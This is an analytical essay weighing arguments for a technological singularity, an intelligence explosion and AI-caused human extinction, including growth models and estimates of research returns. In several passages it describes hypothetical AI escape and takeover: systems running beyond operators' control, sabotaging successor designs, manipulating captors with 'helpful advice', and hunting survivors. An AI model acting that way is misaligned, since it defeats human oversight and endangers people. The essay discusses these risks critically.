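# A technological singularity and human extinction: how plausible is each?

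## What a singularity and human extinction each mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human affairs, caused by technology, after which past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Human extinction is the death of every human being. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often run the two together, since accounts of both feature machines that outdo people at intellectual work. But someone can expect AI to transform society completely without killing anyone, or fear extinction from a cause that doesn't transform society first. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a warning that AI might cause extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented his proposals for global governance of AI as a response to it. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini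 (2025), argues that such exchanges skip the prior question of whether advanced AI will transform society at all.

### From von Neumann's conversation to Kurzweil's rupture

The idea of a singularity predates the term. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to human thought. He expected the line of progress to become vertical by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount.

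The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

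Later writers, including Fisher and Severini, present the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam put no quotation marks around it and did not record which of the speakers chose the word "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence just before the one about the singularity is about von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and intelligent machines do not come up. The passage is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann expected from computers.

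Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 1983 essay he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), today's extinction warnings trace back to that essay. This link is odd, because the quoted lines describe a world nobody can understand and do not mention human deaths.

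Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that animals seldom adapt to problems faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. He reasoned that an entity that could do this faster still would speed up progress by a comparable leap, and that part of this progress would be the creation of even more intelligent entities, each on a shorter time scale. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines. Vinge saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of these would lead to a point at which "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised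 if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, which by itself would bring only a glut of technology.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines and to live for as long as they wished. He distinguished this from a mathematical singularity, where a value grows without limit, as y = 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The growth rates in his forecast stay finite, and the changes would only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" to people who have not enhanced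 themselves.

An exponential curve has no special point at which it turns steep. The "knee" that Kurzweil draws moves whenever someone changes the scale of the axes. He also claims that the growth rate of information technology is itself growing, but that curve has no such point either, because it too is finite on every date. The rupture therefore depends on the people watching the curve as well as on the curve itself. Singular growth, in which a quantity in a model passes every finite level before a fixed date, is a separate and stronger property, and a break in human affairs does not require it.

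By 2025 technology executives were using the word too. In February Elon Musk said that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was already past the event horizon.

### Three claims under one word

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky clearly distinguished the three most important in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he founded. He gave each a modest core claim and a stronger version.

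Steady acceleration is the claim most closely associated with Kurzweil. Its core observation is that technological advances speed up further advances, so anyone judging by the recent past will underestimate the change to come. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

Vinge's claim is about the limits of prediction. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future shaped by greater minds will differ in kind from anything people know. In the strong version of the claim, nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. But this example doesn't establish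 the strong version, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still confidently predict that it will win.

The remaining claim is runaway machine intelligence, which Yudkowsky traces to Good. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction requires each fission to trigger more than one other.

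Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. A forecast that extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts the view that nothing after that arrival is predictable. It also contradicts the runaway view, in which progress would depart from the old trend as soon as faster minds took over the work. Evidence for smooth exponential trends therefore counts slightly against the strong forms of the other two claims, and it is not evidence for the singularity in general.

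More recent papers define the terms more precisely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help build the next) as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the end state.

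Self-improvement may stall before it compounds into an intelligence explosion. Even an intelligence explosion might leave the rest of life moving at roughly its old speed because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, experiments, supply chains and regulation take time however clever the machines are. Self-improving AI is also not the only route to a singularity, since two of Vinge's four routes enhance human intelligence instead.

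### Extinction and its neighbours

Human extinction is far more extreme than the death of billions, though people often speak of it as only slightly worse. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave about eight million, and any one group among them that could feed itself and raise children might in time repopulate the planet. Extinction requires that no such group exist anywhere, whether on remote islands, in polar stations, on ships at sea or in stocked shelters. The cause must either kill everyone or leave groups so small, scattered or damaged that they die out later.

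Having many refuges makes extinction much less likely if their fates are independent. Suppose that 100 isolated groups each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving and recovering. If their fates are independent, the chance that none recovers is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption of independence. If one cause, such as decades without harvests, affects every group, the chance that all fail together can be far higher. The same is true if something searches for survivors and kills them. This is one reason AI occupies a special place in the debate, since a hostile AI system might hunt for survivors in a way that a virus or a dust cloud cannot.

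An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider the ways people treat animals. If humanity survived but was permanently subject to machines, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Estimates of "existential risk" are therefore not estimates of extinction risk, although writers often use them that way.

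Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It might lead to extinction or to something milder. Chan and colleagues sketch a scenario in which capable systems keep running outside their operators' computers, form networks that are hard to contain and work against human interests. They put the marginalisation or extinction of humanity at the extreme end of a range of outcomes.

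Known means are causes of extinction whose mechanism people can describe today, such as nuclear war, pathogens, climate change or an asteroid. AI could contribute to one of these. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each recipient. This asymmetry could make an epidemic much worse, but it would not by itself ensure that the virus reached every isolated population.

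Extinction here means death, so people who alter themselves beyond recognition and go on living have not gone extinct. This definition excludes the world Kurzweil foresaw, with no distinction between human and machine, although some readers would call that the end of the species.

### Four combinations

A singularity and human extinction could both happen, neither could happen, or either could happen without the other. Vinge described three of these four outcomes, and the fourth could happen without intelligent machines.

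| | Humanity survives | Humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **A break** | Vinge's best case: people become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered receive kind treatment | Vinge's dark case: superhuman machines arrive and the human race physically disappears |
| **No break** | Computer hardware levels off, no machine ever "wakes up", and a golden age follows in which progress ends | An asteroid strikes and kills everyone, while technology is much as it is today |

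A singularity is a break that technology brings about and that defeats prediction. The asteroid impact in the lower right-hand case doesn't qualify, although it could be called the largest break of all because human affairs stop. Technology doesn't cause the asteroid, and what follows its impact is easy to predict. A nuclear war that killed everyone would belong in the same place. Technology would have caused it, but physicists and climate scientists could describe the sequence beforehand with what they know now.

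Every cell of the table describes a coherent future, so neither claim implies the other. They may still be correlated. Someone who thinks superhuman machines are likely, and doubts that anyone could control them, has reason to raise both probabilities. That link depends on an argument about machines, not on the definitions of the terms.

### Signs of a break

If a break were under way, several measurable things should change, most directly the pace of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times the present rate, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. To detect the onset, they propose tracking the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. A few companies hold much of the data, and the early stretch of an acceleration looks much like steady exponential growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*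 (2026), a mathematical study of such accelerations, examines how soon an observer could tell the two apart, among other questions.

Explosive growth means the world economy growing about ten times faster than it does today, which would show up in national accounts. Economists often set the threshold at 30 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. Explosive growth is harder to produce than a burst of AI research, because factories, mines and power stations have to keep up with the software.

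Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want, so another sign of a singularity would be lifespans well beyond the present record of 122 years. This sign would confirm a break very late, because even a 120-year-old would need another 30 years to reach 150. Falling death rates among the very old would show up much earlier.

The remaining sign is discoveries that work but that people cannot follow or check. It is the closest to Vinge's meaning and the hardest to measure. Ordinary specialisation does not count, because a few hundred specialists can follow a modern proof in number theory even though most people cannot. The sign would be a body of results that worked in practice, for example in bridges and medicines, but that no expert could explain even after years of study.

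Vinge also expected that, as a singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly. If the singularity were not coming, he expected people to see hardware performance level off. Any of these signs could appear alone. For instance, rapid AI research with ordinary economic growth would be an intelligence explosion but not yet a break in human affairs.

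### Why the two call for different evidence

A claim that a known means could kill everyone can be divided into steps. For an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, someone must make and release it, and it must then spread before people react, kill nearly everyone it infects, reach isolated groups and leave no group of survivors able to recover. Specialists can test many of these steps separately against laboratory results, past epidemics and maps of where people live. The whole sequence can be no more probable than its least probable step, so strong evidence that any one step would fail is enough to reject the claim. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined extinction scenarios involving AI in a similar way.

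No such procedure exists for a break, because the definition includes people's failure to foresee it. If a critic asks what will happen after the break, and how, a proponent can answer that nobody could know. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge went further in 1983, holding that the singularity's arrival was more certain than the technical process behind it, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant. The failure of any particular technology would not refute a claim in that form, and delay need not refute it either. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, for an endless exponential. Kurzweil answered that they disagree only about how long the flattening will take.

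Fisher and Severini conclude that scientific proof cannot settle the underlying questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. That is too strong for the last question, because past rates of progress are recorded and dated forecasts can be shown to be wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published a month before that date, points out that the world's population is still finite. Vinge's forecast can also be checked, since the period it covers ends in 2030.

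Some claims about extinction are hard to refute, as is the prediction of a singularity with no date. Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge did not say what the advice would be, and his argument works only because he did not have to. The claim that a superhuman AI would kill everyone by some method people cannot now imagine relies on the same reasoning. It may be true, but studies of pathogens or warheads cannot refute it, and support for it has to come from evidence about how capable the machines are and what they would aim at.

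## The arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect machines far more capable than people is I. J. Good's 1965 argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) first claimed that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

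Good called this machine the last invention that people will ever need to make. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) ends his quotation there, but a longer version on Bookmate, an e-book service, includes Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit the step that the process repeats. Good does not argue in his famous passage that each machine would pass on enough of an advantage for the next to improve by a similar amount.

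### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could see which premise they would have to deny. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before long, people will build AI, absent defeaters.
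2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A reader can therefore accept his whole argument and still doubt that an explosion would take only months.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the examples of a nuclear war that sets technology back and a decision to prevent the research. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. A law that halts AI research is a defeater, but a discovery that cleverer machines are no better at designing their successors is not, because it would make the third premise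 false.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he argues that engineers can usually improve whatever method first produces AI, for instance by refining a learning algorithm.

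The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI++ means one hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, a chain that starts at the human level reaches AI++ in 49 generations. But if a 10 per cent gain leads to only 5 per cent at the next step, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

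Chalmers regards this thesis as the most promising target for critics. Besides such diminishing returns, he considers the objections that intelligence may have a ceiling and that it may be only weakly linked to skill at design. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that helps a system create other systems with more of that capacity. Other abilities will grow explosively only if they increase along with it. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This matters for extinction because rapid growth in programming skill would not by itself give a system the ability to defeat humanity.

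### From one clever machine to millions of copies

Chan and colleagues published the current form of the argument in September 2026. The group includes machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

In Chan and colleagues' version, an intelligence explosion can start without a machine that surpasses every human. An AI system that matched an expert AI researcher would be enough, because its developer could run many copies at once. To estimate how many, they assume that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly a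 researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that OpenAI will devote all of its capacity to research and none to paying customers. Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

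The copies would then improve the software, and better software would mean more copies or more capable ones. To suggest how large the effect might be, Chan and colleagues ask readers to imagine AI research with a tenth of its present staff, which would surely slow dramatically. That shows today's researchers are needed, but it doesn't show how much extra ones would add. Extra researchers might add little if they had to share the same resources, like extra cooks sharing the same stoves.

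They acknowledge four things that could slow an intelligence explosion. Discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may resist automation, and some steps take a long time no matter who does them. They have only indirect evidence on the tasks that may resist automation, and no direct evidence on the slow steps.

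### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he challenges the assumptions about growth. The hypothesis he disputes predicts a sustained acceleration that takes machines orders of magnitude beyond people, and ordinary exponential growth is too slow for that. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes just under 18 months, and intelligence then grows toward infinity.

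Thorstad holds that a claim as large as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence. When Riley Harris summarised Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would ever count. Measurements of whether AI systems add to research effort faster than the research gets harder could provide such evidence.

Thorstad's best-documented point is that research does get harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put more people and money into the work.

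Defenders of an explosion can accept all these figures. The chip industry's extra researchers had to be people, but in the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, research makes the software more efficient, so the same computers can run more copies of the AI. A commenter under Harris's summary wrote that standard models of economic growth produce acceleration even with strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that economic output can buy more AI workers. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons to demand a strong argument. The dispute is therefore about quantities. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates that favour acceleration in three fields of AI research, though in two of them the plausible range includes the opposite result.

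The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but the remaining tenth stays as slow, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects such obstacles in mines, factories and power supplies as well as in software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that software improvements on existing chips could drive an explosion without waiting for factories. Commenters under Harris's summary add that developers can work around a shortage, for example by designing algorithms that learn from less data.

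Thorstad's own example also allows for a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one. That is roughly what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion, but it would fall far short of the runaway growth that Thorstad set out to refute. Much of their disagreement arises because they are discussing different degrees of acceleration.

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that is hardest to avoid through better software. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

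The time needed to run experiments is a related limit. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated researchers choosing which hypotheses to test. In the simulation, more intelligent researchers choose better but cannot run a test any faster. When physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, even a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish as with digital tests. This result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital fields. Most AI research is digital, but training a frontier model can still take three months or more.

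Thorstad is right that growth faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Both Chalmers and Chan et al. agree that growth must end somewhere. But this does not settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because that depends on how far growth can go first. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit of what physics allows.

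Thorstad also doubts that better computers mean proportionally more intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains.

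Part of that finding depends on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned that rescaling the measure of intelligence can make his argument succeed or fail. Chan and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting copies, since software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many copies. But when progress produces more capable systems, they have to assume that capability converts proportionally into numbers of researchers. This assumption, which they call potentially questionable, is a new form of the proportionality thesis.

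Chalmers's direct evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. One of Harris's commenters offers better support, arguing that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, so there should be plenty of room for better designers. This makes a low limit on intelligence less likely, but it doesn't show how quickly the gains would shrink as intelligence increased.

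### Sixty years without an observed case

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares the theory with what has happened since Good's paper. In those sixty years, he writes, nobody has observed a machine improve itself in a sustained, open-ended way. In experiments, the gains were modest and levelled off after one or two cycles. People designed every major advance of 2023 to 2025. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without any sudden turn, and costs kept climbing.

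The main argument against an intelligence explosion still held in the autumn of 2026. Chan and colleagues, who have good reason to report an explosion if they see one, write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

El Louadi's description of AI as a passive product of human research has held up less well. By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. One automated system had generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Other systems had found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. These examples include several of the activities that a self-sustaining loop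 of accelerating AI research would need, but they do not amount to such a loop.

Some of his evidence could not have shown an explosion. He points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending grew almost fivefold. But gains on a test must shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent. Smooth curves from years when people did nearly all the research can't show what happens once machines do it. And because companies kept adding staff, money and computers, nobody has yet seen whether progress would speed up without those additions. The sixty-year record counts against forecasts of an early explosion, including Good's own forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but it is much weaker evidence about an explosion after full automation.

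Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the quality of the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of scholarly publications in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Many papers define AI by comparison with people or in terms of consciousness. In one paper, AI develops motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss the infrastructure, companies and politics that any AI system depends on.

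Bareis and colleagues openly argue for turning attention to the present harms of AI, and they say most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. Their search also predates the evidence from 2026. Their review gives good reason to distrust claims supported only by citing this literature. It doesn't refute Good or Chalmers, because neither argument depends on a machine being conscious, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

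### What argument alone can establish

An argument can show that an intelligence explosion is coherent and identify what would have to be true for it to happen. Chalmers's premises do this well, and anyone who rejects his conclusion has to say which of them fails. Argument can also refute bad objections, such as the claim that diminishing returns rule out acceleration in principle.

The argument for an intelligence explosion cannot establish the size of the returns, a date or a probability. The proportionality thesis is a claim about how particular systems respond to particular improvements, so reasoning about the word "intelligence" cannot settle it. Measurements of those responses are still poor. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the course of automated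 AI research.

### Extinction with and without an explosion

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the prospect of an explosion to argue that AI could cause human extinction. Harris notes that doubt about the explosion might weaken confidence in that conclusion. How much it should depends on how dangerous AI would be with and without an explosion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent if an explosion happens and 1 per cent if it doesn't. Lowering the estimated probability of an explosion from 20 to 5 per cent would then lower the estimated total risk from 2.8 to about 1.5 per cent. If AI were equally dangerous either way, the estimated total risk would stay the same.

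Chan and colleagues give three reasons to think an intelligence explosion would raise the danger. First, threats could arrive faster than society can adapt, especially if models with dangerous biological skills appear before the safeguards against misuse. Second, people could lose oversight. As they do less of the research, they lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, and a system with hostile aims could corrupt the design of its successors. Third, power could become concentrated. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first.

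Of these risks, only the loss of control leads directly to extinction in their account. To cause extinction, a pandemic or a war would still have to reach every isolated group, and a permanent dictatorship would leave people alive.

None of the three strictly needs an intelligence explosion. Luuk distinguishes the harm an agent does through new discoveries from the harm it does with existing know-how or direct access. An agent of ordinary ability could cause a disaster if someone gave it control of a sufficiently dangerous system, or if it got past a weak barrier protecting one. Luuk does not show that this could kill everyone, but this route does not require superintelligence. Known means of causing a disaster, such as nuclear war, require no AI breakthrough.

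Rapid change does not require a self-improvement loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, a century of technological progress might take a decade, even if computing power stopped growing. Dangerous inventions could then arrive faster than governments could learn to handle them. People could also lose control gradually, as states hand more of their functions to machines and need fewer people's cooperation.

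An explosion might also reduce some risks. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could speed up safety research and medical cures, and in fields such as computer security, defences might keep pace with attacks. Good's opening claim, that survival depends on building the machine early, holds only if such benefits outweigh the new dangers. That in turn requires the machine to meet his proviso and stay under control.

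## Mathematical models of self-accelerating AI progress

Because the dispute over an intelligence explosion is largely about quantities, mathematical models can help by identifying the values at which the outcome changes. Many of them build on a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems on some scale, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability does not affect the speed, and A rises in a straight line. If r is ½, A grows with the square of time. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A approaches infinity as a fixed date nears, which is singular growth.

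Small differences in r matter enormously, but only after a while. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r at 1.2, the first doubling takes about eleven months, and each later one takes 87 per cent as long as the last. Together, the doublings never take more than 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or about 7.1 years, however many there are. After one year, though, the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 10 per cent, so an observer with noisy data could not tell which curve AI was following.

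The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he is not sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. In physics, an infinity in a model often means that something the model leaves out must take over before that point. The serious claim is that growth follows the curve for a while, and even a short while can be enough for a very large increase. In the last column of the table, A rises from about 400 to more than 300 million between the fifth and seventh years.

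### Jones's equation with machines as the researchers

The exponent r has an economic interpretation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, a fourfold advance in technology halves the percentage growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve. A fixed number of human researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially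 in the past because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could multiply the researchers much more directly. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research, with AI doing all the work. More efficient software runs proportionally more copies of the AI, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

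If C stays constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ > β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Ord points out that the amount of AI labour explodes in this model, which doesn't include intelligence at all. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he adds that there is still no proper model of that process.

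### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers often estimate the ratio λ/β instead of estimating λ and β separately. Under Jones's equation, technology in steady growth grows λ/β times as fast as the research effort behind it. If AI software has improved faster than that effort has grown, the ratio is above 1.

Confusingly, this ratio is also often called r. The ratio and the exponent cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. In the worked example, an exponent of 1.1 would put the asymptote, where the curve becomes vertical, at 14.3 years instead of 7.1.

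*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates of the returns for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates also extend below it. Eth and Davidson likewise concluded in 2025 that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

The data behind such estimates are poor, since both research effort and its results are hard to measure. The estimates also describe a period when research effort grew fairly steadily. In an explosion it would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and λ and β might not keep their old values.

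*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several fields of research. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if software research alone does not pass the threshold. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to singular growth within six years. That timing depends on the calibration, which relies on the same kind of weak data that makes the estimates of r so wide.

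### Computing power as the bottleneck

Calculations based on L = C × A assume that running more AI researchers on the same computers remains useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, questions this. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it argues that if researchers and computing power complement each other, software can drive an acceleration only until computing power runs short. How long that takes depends on how strong the complementarity is. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this, but noted that such complementarities are common elsewhere in the economy.

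Economists describe this with a formula in which a number ρ measures how well one input can replace another. If the two inputs have equal weight, the pace of research is:

pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is below 0, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. In an example from Forethought's essay, ρ is −0.2, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Equal weights on the two inputs give a ceiling of 2⁵, or 32. With those weights, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast.

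The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, falling to 4 at ρ = −0.5 and rising to 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Near the ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing, λ drops out of the exponent, and diminishing returns dominate again, so singular growth is impossible. But a thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into about twelve days while it lasted, which is well within what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

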